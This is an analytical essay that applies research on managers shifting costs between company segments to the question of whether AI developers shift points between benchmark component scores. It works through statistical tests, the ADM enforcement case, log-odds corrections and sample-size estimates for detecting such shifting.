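A more serious difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that readers may already know much of the noise. A reader who knows the number of questions can estimate the sampling error of each score without looking at the spread of the scores, but still doesn't know how evenly a system's ability carries over from one subject to another. The theory applies to the extent that readers use the spread to judge this. If they look only at the total and its confidence interval, the developer has no reason to shift scores.

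Even with a fixed total, managers can raise one unit's result without lowering another's by leaving some costs unassigned. Wang and Ettredge (2015), in *Discretionary allocation of corporate income to segments*, concluded that the resulting gaps between the units' sum and the total partly reflect incentives to obscure differences between units. The incentives in the theory still apply in this case. Raising the worst result when the news is good improves both the mean and the consistency, whereas raising the best result when the news is bad improves the mean and makes the other results less convincing.

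The last assumption is that reporters care about how readers judge their overall ability. Harbaugh and colleagues get the same prediction if a manager wants to maximise the probability readers assign to q exceeding μ, as someone hoping for promotion might. Risk-averse readers dislike uncertainty as well as low ability, which further strengthens the case for a small spread when the news is good. When the news is bad, a larger spread raises their estimate of ability but may also make them more uncertain, so the manager could prefer either a larger or a smaller spread.

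### When one component matters most

Some reporters care mainly about a particular component. *Valuation-driven profit transfer among corporate segments* (You, 2014) studied companies whose units belong to industries that investors value differently. A dollar of profit adds more to a company's estimated value if it appears in a highly valued industry, so managers have an incentive to move profits there, even if investors aren't fooled in equilibrium. The paper found abnormally high reported profits in highly valued units and abnormally low ones in the others, especially in companies whose units' valuations differed widely.

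The closest equivalent in AI is a flagship benchmark that customers and journalists look at first. A developer wants that score to be high whether the total is good or bad. Raising it usually reduces the spread of component scores if the flagship is one of the weaker components, and increases the spread if it is already the strongest. If the flagship's rank is unrelated to whether the total beat expectations, comparing the spread in reports that beat expectations with the spread in those that missed may show no difference, even when scores were heavily shifted. It would be better to test whether the flagship score itself is higher than expected.

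The developer still has to choose which component pays for the increase, and the general incentive can return there. In the earlier five-subject example, the true scores of 90, 84, 80, 76 and 70 have a standard deviation of 6.8 (dividing by n). Suppose the flagship is the subject at 76, and the developer wants to report 80:

| Where the 4 points come from | Reported scores | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
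| The best subject | 86, 84, 80, 80, 70 | 5.5 |
| The worst subject | 90, 84, 80, 80, 66 | 7.9 |

A developer who also cared about the reader's view of overall ability would take the points from the best subject after good news and from the worst after bad news. Comparing the spread could still detect something in that case.

A pass mark on a safety component can reverse the prediction that component scores spread out more when the total is disappointing. Suppose buyers require a score of at least 90% for refusing dangerous requests. A developer whose system scores 86% will want to raise the reported score to 90%, whatever the total. If 86% was the lowest component score, raising it will usually reduce the spread. Systems with disappointing totals probably miss the pass mark more often, so this narrowing would be most common among them. A tester who found smaller spreads in weak reports might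 wrongly conclude that nobody was shifting scores.

Competition gives companies another reason to even out the profits they report across units, since a very profitable unit can attract rivals. Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006) measured the gap between the highest and lowest unit profits before and after a 1997 change in US accounting rules in *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*. Companies with more to lose from competitors reported smaller gaps, and the rule change had little effect on this tendency. Companies that depended more on outside finance reported larger gaps, particularly after the change, which is consistent with an incentive to give investors more information.

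*Product Market Competition and Firms' Disclosure of Cross-segment Differences in Performance* (Königsgruber, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes existing competitors from potential entrants. Companies facing more potential entrants disclosed smaller differences in performance between their units, while those with more existing competitors disclosed larger ones. The proposed explanation is that companies in crowded markets are less likely to have unusual profits to hide.

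Companies probably have more to hide from competitors in good years, when one unit may be doing exceptionally well. Harbaugh and colleagues recognise that hiding such a unit would also make good news look more consistent than bad news, even if the manager had no interest in persuading anyone of their ability. If the threat of competition were equally strong in good and bad years, it would reduce the spread between units' reported results in both, without changing the difference between good and bad years.

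## Comparing the spread of components in good and bad years: evidence from company accounts

The spread comparison needs many reports in which outsiders can check the total and the reporter has some control over the components, and US company accounts provide them. Auditors check the whole company's profit, while managers decide how to divide shared costs, such as head-office salaries and computer systems, among its business units, or segments.

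*Segment Profit/Loss and the Limitations of a "Management Approach"* (Durney, Gee and Wiebe, 2025) explains that US rules give managers this freedom on the assumption that investors benefit from seeing the profit measure managers use internally. In its 2015 accounts, quoted by Harbaugh and colleagues, General Electric warned that its chief executive might exclude items such as restructuring charges and legal settlements from segment profit.

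Auditors do little to limit this discretion, according to Hurtt, Lail and MacGregor (2013) in *The Relationship Between Segment-Level Manipulations And Audit Fees*. For segments, they mainly check that the company uses the same measures internally and externally. The rules did not require companies to allocate head-office costs to their main segments. Shifting profit between segments also has an advantage over shifting it between years, because moving profit forward from next year reduces next year's profit.

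### Measuring the abnormal spread

Harbaugh and colleagues measure a segment's result by its return on assets (operating profit divided by assets). The average of these returns, weighted by assets, equals the return of all the segments together, so moving costs between segments does not change it. They define the reported spread as the weighted standard deviation of these returns.

Segments also differ for ordinary reasons, so the test needs an estimate of what the spread would be without shifting. Harbaugh and colleagues derive one from segment sales, which companies record before they divide up any costs. Managers can influence sales too, for example by changing the price one segment charges another, but they have less room to do so. The simplest version of the estimate assumes that a segment with 75% of the sales bears 75% of the costs:

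predicted profit = segment sales − (segment sales / total sales) × total costs.

Suppose a company has two segments with assets of $100 million each. One has sales of $150 million and the other $50 million, and total costs are $180 million. The formula assigns costs of $135 million and $45 million, which leaves profits of $15 million and $5 million. The predicted returns are 15% and 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company reports profits of $13 million and $7 million instead, the standard deviation is 3 points.

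The abnormal spread is the log of the reported standard deviation minus the log of the predicted one, here ln 3 − ln 5 = −0.51. This difference could easily have an innocent explanation, since the larger segment may be in a business with higher costs. An industry-adjusted version of the estimate allows for this by assigning more costs to segments in industries where single-business companies typically spend more per dollar of sales.

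The last step is a regression across all companies and years:

abnormal spread = β₀ + β₁ × (good year) + controls + error.

"Good year" equals 1 if the company's return on assets was higher than the previous year's and 0 if it wasn't. The controls are the calendar year and the absolute size of average profits and sales. The null hypothesis, β₁ = 0, allows the predictions to be wrong as long as any bias is the same in good and bad years. If managers even out good results and spread out bad ones to influence how readers judge their ability, β₁ should be negative.

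### The results

The data cover 4,297 companies and 23,276 company-years from 1976 to 2014. Harbaugh and colleagues dropped companies that had ever had a segment in financial services or regulated utilities, and ignored segments with less than a tenth of the assets of the company's largest segment. They also required a company to report the same segments as in the previous year, so the test does not cover managers who merge or drop a segment to hide its results. Half the company-years had only two segments, and just under half counted as good years.

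They then built a placebo sample from companies with a single business. For a company with a paint segment and a toy segment, for example, they would find an independent paint maker and an independent toy maker of similar size and profit and treat the pair as one company. Nobody can shift costs between two separate companies, so a sound test should detect no cost shifting in these pairs.

The table gives the change in each log spread in good years, with standard errors in brackets:

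| Spread | Real companies | Placebo sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profits | −0.098 (0.015) | 0.023 (0.018) |
| Sales | 0.015 (0.014) | 0.009 (0.017) |
| Profits relative to prediction, proportional costs | −0.111 (0.018) | 0.018 (0.022) |
| Profits relative to prediction, industry-adjusted costs | −0.088 (0.020) | 0.029 (0.024) |

A change of −0.111 means the spread, relative to prediction, was about 10.5% smaller in good years than in bad ones. The estimate is six times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The spread of sales hardly changed.

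The placebo sample is smaller, with 17,192 observations, but an effect as large as the one in real companies would almost certainly have shown up in it. Its proportional-cost estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06.

The prediction could have produced a false result because it divides costs in proportion to sales. This gives every segment the same profit margin, so the predicted spread is the company's margin multiplied by the spread of sales relative to assets. A higher margin in a good year raises the predicted spread and makes the reported one look abnormally small, even if no manager has moved anything. The controls for average profits and sales should remove this effect, and the published figures suggest that they do. If the margin made no difference, the third estimate in the table would equal the first minus the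 second, or −0.112, and it is −0.111. Without those controls, the estimate more than doubles, to −0.253.

Managers would need to shift only small amounts of profit to produce this pattern. The median standard deviation of segment returns was 7.6 points, which for two segments of equal size means a gap of about 15 points. A 10.5% difference in that gap between good and bad years is about 1.6 points. If managers narrow the gap in good years by as much as they widen it in bad ones, they change it by 0.8 points each time, which means moving 0.4 points of return from one segment to the other. For segments with assets of $1 billion each, that is $4 million of profit. The true figure may be larger, because last year's profit is only a rough guide to what investors expected, and misclassifying years as good or bad shrinks the measured difference.

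### Other explanations

Segments might differ more in bad times because some markets collapse while others hold up. If so, sales should also be more uneven in bad times, and the same pattern should appear in the placebo sample, which comes from the same industries and years. Neither happened in the main test. But when Harbaugh and colleagues defined a good year as one in which the company beat its industry average, the spread of sales did fall in good years, by 0.126 (standard error 0.024). Segments may therefore be naturally somewhat more even in good times, unless managers had already evened out the sales. The spread of profits still fell by more than sales predicted, by 0.180 with proportional costs and 0.149 with industry-adjusted costs.

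Write-downs are harder to rule out. If a company decides that a factory is worth $50 million less than its accounts show, it may charge the loss to one segment. The company's profit then falls and the spread between its segments rises, with no change in sales. Harbaugh and colleagues reply that write-downs should produce the same pattern in the placebo sample. That depends on how they classified the years. Their description suggests that they took the spreads from the matched companies but kept the real company's good and bad years. If so, a write-down at the independent toy maker would raise the placebo spread without causing the year to be classified as bad, and comparison with the placebo sample could not rule out write-downs as the explanation.

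They also changed the definition of a good year so that a loss in one segment could not affect it. All of these estimates use the full 23,276 observations:

| A good year is one in which the company beat last year's | Proportional costs | Industry-adjusted costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total profit | −0.111 | −0.088 |
| Total sales | −0.171 | −0.128 |
| Profit, leaving out the segment that declined most | −0.091 | −0.071 |
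| Profit, leaving out the segment that improved most | −0.150 | −0.124 |

The second and third rows test whether write-downs explain the effect. A write-down does not reduce sales, and a large one would usually make its segment the one that declined most. The effect remains in both rows, which rules out the objection that the write-downs themselves create the bad years. Companies may still take more write-downs when business is poor, since a segment that loses customers is likely to have overvalued factories as well.

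The last row addresses the concern that managers hide a very profitable segment from competitors. If one star segment both made the year good and gave managers something to hide, leaving it out of the definition of a good year should weaken the effect. The effect became stronger instead, but some of the increase may be arithmetic. When the other segments do well, they tend to catch up with the star, which narrows the spread without any shifting. Leaving out the segment that declined most has the opposite bias, because the other segments pull further away from it when they do well. The −0.091 in the third row is therefore more persuasive.

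Taxes could also give companies a reason to move profit around. Harbaugh and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result, because the effect was −0.132 in the years up to 1997, when multinational tax schemes were probably less common, and −0.076 afterwards. Comparing each company only with itself, over periods when it reported the same segments, gave −0.090 with proportional costs and −0.056 with industry-adjusted costs, so permanent differences between companies explain at most part of the pattern. Predicting costs from each segment's average share of the company's costs over the whole of each period, including later years, gave a similar result.

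Harbaugh and colleagues use the sum of segment profits as the total, not the audited profit, and this remains a weakness. Gutsche and Rif (2018), in *The Shortcomings of Segment Reporting and their Impact on Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts*, found that analysts made larger errors when the profitability calculated from a company's segment figures was further from the company-wide figure. A manager who leaves costs unassigned to any segment raises the sum of segment profits, and may be able to make a bad year count as a good one. The pattern Harbaugh and colleagues found was at least as strong (−0.131) among companies that did not report a separate headquarters segment, but those companies can have unassigned costs too.

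### New chief executives and larger budgets

If managers shift profits to influence how people judge their ability, new chief executives should do it more, because boards and investors know less about them. Harbaugh and colleagues compared the first two years of a chief executive's tenure with later years, using a smaller sample of 5,253 observations:

| Standard for a good year | Later years | First two years | Difference (standard error) |
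| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's profit | −0.087 | −0.197 | −0.110 (0.081) |
| Industry average | −0.063 | −0.348 | −0.285 (0.093) |

The effect is at least twice as large for new chief executives under either standard, but the difference is statistically significant only under the second. This gives the theory some support, which would be stronger if the difference were significant under both standards, especially since the main result relies on the first.

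The effect should also be larger for companies that have more costs they can move. Harbaugh and colleagues used the average ratio of costs to sales as a stand-in for the distortion budget and found the expected pattern. With last year's profit as the standard, their estimates imply a change in spread of about −0.03 for a company that spends 80 cents per dollar of sales and −0.09 for one that spends 90 cents. These figures come from a different sample, of about 26,500 observations, so they can't be compared directly with the main results.

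The ratio is a doubtful measure of the budget. A company that spends 90 cents per dollar of sales has a 10% margin, and one that spends 98 cents has a 2% margin. Cutting costs by one cent per dollar raises the first margin by a tenth and the second by half, and the predicted spread changes with the margin. Companies with high costs could therefore show a larger effect partly because the prediction is less stable for them.

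### A pattern across thousands of companies, and one company

The evidence supports the claim that, across companies in general, reported segment profits are more alike in good years than expected from their sales, and that deliberate cost allocation is a plausible reason. It can't show that a particular company shifted anything. The log spread of profits has a standard deviation of 1.145 across company-years, more than ten times the average difference between good and bad years. If the log spreads are roughly normal, a randomly chosen good-year report has a smaller spread than a randomly chosen bad-year report about 52% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

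A recent enforcement case shows how little a real shift can change the spread. Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a large US food processor, has three segments, and it promoted the smallest, Nutrition, to investors as a source of growth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), ADM used rebates and price changes on sales between its segments to move profit from the other two into Nutrition: $4.7 million in 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. ADM and two former executives settled without admitting or denying the findings. Fortune (2026) reported that a third, the former finance chief, still faced fraud charges.

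ADM later published corrected segment results in ADM's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. Adding a shift of the 2022 size to the corrected figures for that year, with year-end assets, gives:

| Segment | Assets ($ million) | Corrected profit ($ million) | Return | Return after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ag Services and Oilseeds | 28,657 | 4,401 | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| Carbohydrate Solutions | 6,801 | 1,413 | 20.8% | 20.7% |
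| Nutrition | 10,615 | 668 | 6.3% | 6.4% |

The weighted standard deviation falls from 3.29 points to 3.26, or about 1%, which no test of the spread could distinguish from ordinary variation. Yet the same $9.1 million raised Nutrition's reported growth for the year from 5% to 7%. In 2021, the shift let Nutrition reach its 20% growth target when it would otherwise have grown by 17%.

The direction fits the theory, because ADM had already beaten its fourth-quarter guidance in late 2022 when it raised the reported profit of Nutrition, the segment with the lowest return. But the SEC describes a different motive. ADM had promised investors that Nutrition would grow by 15% to 20% a year, and part of its managers' pay depended on Nutrition's profit, so ADM wanted to raise that profit whether or not the company's total was good. A study that pooled ADM with thousands of other companies would count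 it as weak evidence for the theory, even though the desire to make good news look consistent may have played no part.

The case against ADM relied on internal messages and sales contracts, which showed employees looking for adjustments of a chosen size. The adjustments were not visible in the company's total. In March 2024 ADM stated that correcting the segment figures had no effect on its consolidated earnings.

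### Other studies of profit shifting

Other researchers have looked for shifting by checking which segments gain. According to Hurtt and colleagues, earlier work by Lail and colleagues found that managers move expenses between their core businesses and "corporate" or other non-core segments to improve the core's results. This can raise every core segment's results at once, so it may leave the spread between them unchanged.

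Hurtt and colleagues took each core segment's profit per dollar of sales, subtracted the industry average, and added up the differences for each company. Companies with higher sums paid higher audit fees, and their audits took longer. There was also some evidence that these companies were more likely to correct their accounts later. A high sum can reflect good management instead of manipulation, because segments that really outperform their industries also raise it. Hurtt and colleagues adjusted for unusual performance, but the result depends on how well that adjustment works.

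Haifeng You's study, which found abnormally high profits in segments that investors value highly, also examined how outsiders value companies with several segments. They commonly multiply each segment's profit by the price investors pay per dollar of profit in that segment's industry, then add up the results. The study found that this method tends to overestimate the company's value, with larger errors when the industries' valuations differ more. Moving profit into a highly valued segment would have this effect, though other causes are possible.

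These studies and the spread comparison all rely on profits as indirect evidence of cost shifting, because outsiders could rarely see how companies divided their shared costs. But the November 2023 change to US rules also requires companies to disclose significant segment expenses, which can include shared costs and allocated head-office overhead, according to the accounting firm RSM. Where companies provide this detail, researchers can compare the actual allocations in good and bad years instead of predicting them from sales.

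## Comparing the spread of scores in AI benchmark reports

Each part of the spread comparison that Harbaugh and colleagues ran on company accounts has an AI counterpart:

| Company test | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| Business segment | Subject, language or benchmark |
| Return on assets | Component score |
| Segment assets, used as weights | Component weights, such as numbers of questions |
| Company-wide return | Verified total |
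| Last year's return, or the industry average | The previous model's total, or a rival's |
| Profit predicted from sales | Score predicted from data the developer can't alter |
| Pairs of single-business companies | Open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored by outsiders |

A limited search of preprints and the web found no published study that applies the test to AI reports.

The most similar check is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates each model's general capability from its scores on many benchmarks. The check compared estimates from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with estimates from ten that they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, while models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large (average p-value 0.22),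 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, with the scores the same models got under a range of prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median. Both studies look for scores that are too high overall, which shifting points between components under a fixed total would not produce. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark reports include a measure of spread, but as a description of the model rather than a test of the developer's honesty.

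### Finding comparable reports

Tables of scores by language most closely resemble company accounts, because the same components recur from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* includes such a table for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages. It gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score, so a tester also needs the English score to calculate the accuracy in each language.

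Whole benchmarks are harder to use as components. AI developers share no common set of benchmarks and tend to publish those that make their own models look good, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations across 148 benchmarks, but the average configuration has scores on only about 15. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares the model's results with those of other models, notes that different labs' scores on CyScenarioBench come from different tasks.

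The tester also has to decide what total a model must exceed to beat expectations. This could be the previous model's total or a rival's, but developers often copy these figures from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took at least some comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the rival models under one setup.

Small improvements may also be noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes one model's average scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, ranging from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings. Chance could explain that range. A tester using this benchmark to judge whether a model beat its predecessor by three points would often be wrong.

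### The ceiling at 100%

The largest problem is the lack of room near 100%. Its size is easiest to see with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a model's subjects differ by a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. In percentage terms, the spread is then roughly

p(1 − p) × 0.5,

where p is the average score. As an illustration:

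| Average score | Standard deviation of subject scores |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 12.0 points |
| 70% | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 2.4 points |

As the score rises from 60% to 90%, the spread falls by more than 60%, even if nobody has shifted any scores. An honest improvement from 80% to 82.7% is enough to match the fall of about 11% in companies. Starting from 90%, a gain of 1.2 points is enough.

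Improvements of this size are routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's average over several subjects rose by the same amount, the formula predicts that the spread would shrink by about 12%. Comparing raw percentages would therefore make honest developers appear to be shifting scores.

Below 50% the effect reverses, because scores also bunch near zero. An honest rise from 20% to 30% widens the spread from 8 points to 10.5, and this widening could hide shifting. Lin and Lin found bunching at both ends in one set of models, with scores near zero on the AIME mathematics competition and near 100% on the easier MATH-500.

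Researchers in other fields often allow for a change in the mean by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* (Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for crop yields, where the spread usually grows with the mean. For high percentages, this method makes the problem worse. In the table, the ratio falls from 20% (12 divided by 60) to 5% (4.5 divided by 90), a drop of 75%.

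Harbaugh and colleagues had a milder version of the problem because sales can't fall below zero. They got similar results after leaving out companies with very low sales in one segment. An AI tester could likewise drop components that score above 90%, but that might remove much of a strong model's report. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages 93.2% over the 16 languages of Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*.

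### Working in log-odds

A better remedy is to convert every component score to log-odds before calculating the spread. In the illustration, the standard deviation is then 0.5 whatever the average. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the tester should first correct for guessing by replacing each score p with (p − 0.25)/0.75.

Sampling noise in log-odds, however, grows as scores approach the ceiling. With n questions and a score of p, its variance is about 1/(np(1 − p)). With 100 questions per subject, the standard error is 0.20 at a score of 60% and 0.33 at 90%. Combined with a true spread of 0.5, this gives observed spreads of 0.54 and 0.60. The model with the higher total therefore seems about 11% less even, which could cancel out a shifting effect as large as the one in companies.

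The tester can correct for noise in the scores by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance. This correction is unreliable for subjects with few questions. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, which statisticians usually avoid by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one, and the subtraction can leave a negative variance. Translated benchmarks need a smaller correction because a question that is hard in one language is usually hard in the others, so it lowers all the scores together and adds little to their spread. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation, but a tester would need the individual answers to use them.

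Even a perfect correction leaves real differences between models. An earlier version of the language page from Anthropic covered Claude Opus 4.1 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The standard deviations below use nine of its languages and assume English accuracies of 90% for Opus and 85% for Haiku, so they are only illustrations:

| | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German, relative to English | 97.7% | 94.3% |
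| Swahili, relative to English | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba, relative to English | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Standard deviation in accuracy points | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Standard deviation in log-odds | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Haiku's spread is more than twice Opus's in accuracy points and still over 50% larger in log-odds, so the ceiling explains only part of the difference. The rest is probably because the smaller model is weaker in languages with less training text.

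Components can also improve at different rates. Lin and Lin fit each benchmark with a curve with its own difficulty, b, and slope, a. On a scale similar to log-odds, a model of ability θ scores a(θ − b). Suppose one component has a = 1 and b = 0, and a harder one has a = 1.5 and b = 1. A model of ability 1 scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a model of ability 2 scores 2 and 1.5. The gap between the components halves because the harder one has a steeper slope.

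A tester can estimate how the spread changes with the total instead of assuming a formula. Senior, Gosby and colleagues (2016) did this in *Meta-analysis of variance*, using the body weights of 16 groups of dieters. Heavier groups had more variable weights. After allowing for this, they found that the standard deviation was 10.5% lower on calorie-restricted diets than on low-carbohydrate ones. A tester comparing AI reports could likewise control for the total, but this would work only if some reports that beat expectations had similar totals to some that missed them.

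### A substitute for sales

A substitute for segment sales has to track honest component scores while staying outside the developer's control. The best candidate is an outsider's results on a similar test with the same breakdown. Artificial Analysis runs Global-MMLU-Lite itself and publishes the scores by language, so a tester could calculate

abnormal spread = log spread in the developer's table − log spread in the outsider's table,

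using log-odds and the same languages in both. A model with a real weakness in Yoruba would have a large spread in both tables, which would largely cancel out. Shifting would affect only the developer's.

If no outsider has tested the same components, scores on other benchmarks might help predict the component scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in missing entries in tables, including tables of benchmark scores. It predicted scores better than a standard statistical method on two collections and worse on two others, one of them based on MMLU, the English test that Global-MMLU extends. Predictions like these tend to be too close to the average, which makes the predicted spread too small. This would bias the test if strong models were easier to predict than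 weak ones.

The previous model's component scores are easier to find, but they usually come from the same developer, who may have shifted those too.

### Open-weight models as a placebo sample

Open-weight models suit a placebo sample because outsiders can run them on any benchmark, so the developer has no chance to shift the scores. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran 36 of these models, from five families, on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how evenly each model performed across the parts of each benchmark.

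Results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that honest scores could produce an effect in either direction. Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. When the researchers followed two OLMo models through training, evenness dipped early and then rose steadily, while accuracy changed only slightly. A placebo sample of mostly Qwen models might therefore produce a different result from one of mostly Gemma models.

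Careful matching, as in the company test, would reduce this risk. A tester could match each report to an open-weight model with a similar total, release date and, if the developer discloses it, size. The tester should classify each placebo model as good or bad news by its own total, so that anything that lowers that total counts against the right model.

The evenness measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use can't replace the standard deviation. It divides each subject's gap from the average by a typical gap for that model, so doubling all the gaps usually leaves it unchanged. To measure the spread, a tester would have to go back to the scores for each part of the benchmark.

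### How many reports the test needs

The log of a standard deviation calculated from k components has a standard error of about 1/√(2(k − 1)), using the formula in Senior and colleagues. With 10 components, this is 0.24. To detect a true difference d in the log spread 80% of the time, at a size of 5%, the number of reports needed on each side is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × 1/(2(k − 1)) ÷ d².

For 10 components and a difference of 0.11, roughly the one in companies, this gives 73 reports that beat expectations and 73 that missed them. Some other illustrations:

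| Components per report | Reports per side, difference of 0.11 | Reports per side, difference of 0.22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 163 | 41 |
| 10 | 73 | 19 |
| 20 | 35 | 9 |

These figures assume that all honest models have the same true spread. If their true log spreads vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test needs 397 reports per side instead of 73. If the standard deviation is 1.145, as it is among companies, the test needs about 1,700.

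The formula also treats the components as a new random sample in each report. When every report covers the same languages, honest spreads may vary less than it implies. In the earlier table from Anthropic, the standard deviation of the nine languages relative to English was between 5.7 and 6.6 points for four of the five models, and 13.7 for Haiku 4.5. If reports varied only as much as the first four models, about 7 reports per side would be enough to detect a difference of 0.11. If they varied as much as all five, it would take about 180 per side. Five related models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the number of reports needed depends on which models the tester includes.

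Large shifts are much easier to detect. In the earlier five-subject example, moving 4 points from the best subject to the worst cuts the spread in log-odds from 0.51 to 0.33, which lowers the log of the spread by 0.46. If every developer with good news made this shift and nobody with bad news shifted anything, about 10 reports from each group would be enough to detect it. If honest log spreads varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 29 from each group would be enough.

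### Why bad news is rare

Among companies, 49.6% of the annual results counted as good news, because listed companies have to publish accounts in bad years too. But an AI developer can keep a disappointing model private or train it further before announcing it, so most announcements are good news, at least compared with the previous model. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 "across the board".

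This imbalance makes the test much less efficient. If only 5% of reports have bad news, meaning they fall short of expectations, then with 10 components and a difference of 0.11, the tester would need about 760 reports to find the necessary 38 with bad news. Even with unlimited good-news reports, the tester would still need at least 37 with bad news.

The bad news that developers do publish may also be unusual. A developer might publish modest scores for a small model because its main attraction is its low price. If small models naturally score less evenly, as Haiku 4.5 did across languages, reports with bad news will have larger spreads, which a tester could easily mistake for shifting.

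More reports would count as bad news if the standard were higher. Readers probably expect each new model to improve on the last by the usual amount, so a smaller improvement would disappoint them. If the tester used the median improvement as the standard, about half the reports would fall below it. The tester could also use a rival's total, preferably one measured by an outsider, since developers choose which rivals to include in their tables.

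Neither standard accounts for models that developers never announced. A developer may be more willing to release a disappointing model if it has one outstanding result to advertise. Published reports of disappointing models would then show a larger spread of scores than reports of good ones, as the theory of shifting predicts, even if every published score were honest.

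## Testing components against predicted scores

Comparing the spread of component scores usually takes many reports, and it can't show which component a developer raised. A second family of tests examines each component separately, using other information about a model to predict its score on that component. The residual is the reported score minus the predicted score. If a developer moved points from subject A to subject B, the residual should be too low for A and too high for B.

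Finding both positive and negative residuals is, by itself, little evidence of misreporting. The total is the one figure known to be right, so it is sensible for the tester to adjust the predictions so that their weighted average equals it. The weighted residuals then always add up to zero, so honest reports also have some residuals above zero and some below. The tester has to judge whether the residuals are larger than ordinary prediction errors, so the accuracy of the predictions limits how reliable the test can be.

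### How predictable benchmark scores are

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how far this holds in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then kept the models with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least 8. This left a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells filled. Most of the scores came from AI developers, so some may already be distorted.

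They found that the table is effectively rank 2. A table has rank 1 if every score is the product of one number for the model and one number for the benchmark. In a table of rank 2, every score is the sum of two such products:

score of model m on benchmark b = u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b).

Two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark then determine every cell. Real scores never fit this exactly, but when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, two products gave the smallest error. Two products also explained more than 90% of the variation between models in small parts of the table with no gaps, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13.

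The first factor is close to general ability. The second separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at competition maths and web searches.

To predict a missing score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert percentages to log-odds and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They add an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a rank-2 correction, then convert the result back to a percentage. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

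The median error was 4.6 points, but a few errors were much larger. If the errors were normally distributed, that median would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Accuracy also varied about 40-fold between models. Predictions were better for benchmarks that had many known scores or correlated closely with another benchmark in the table. For the 20% of scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos rated as most predictable, the median error was 1.8 points, so a tester could limit the test to highly predictable components.

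Testers would most want to check new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 new models from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error on the unknown scores because they count each known score as an error of zero.

### Predicting the 57 subjects of MMLU

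MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, assembled results from a public leaderboard into a table of 5,452 models' scores in every subject, with no gaps.

Smola predicts a model's unknown subject scores by linear regression on the known ones, using the correlations between subjects. For example, if the only known score is one standard deviation above average, and that subject has a correlation of 0.9 with a second subject, the predicted score for the second is about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

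For models left out of the fitting, one well-chosen subject explained 86% of the variance in the other subjects. Five subjects explained 92%, and ten explained 94.5%. One set of five was professional psychology, elementary mathematics, college mathematics, abstract algebra and a "miscellaneous" category.

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues compared this standard regression with their table-filling system, MatrixFormer. With 15 of the 57 subjects known, the regression had a root-mean-square error of 0.271 standard deviations, against 0.290 for MatrixFormer. If scores on a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, 0.271 is about 4 points. Smola's result with ten subjects implies a smaller error, about 0.23 standard deviations, probably because of a better method for choosing the known subjects.

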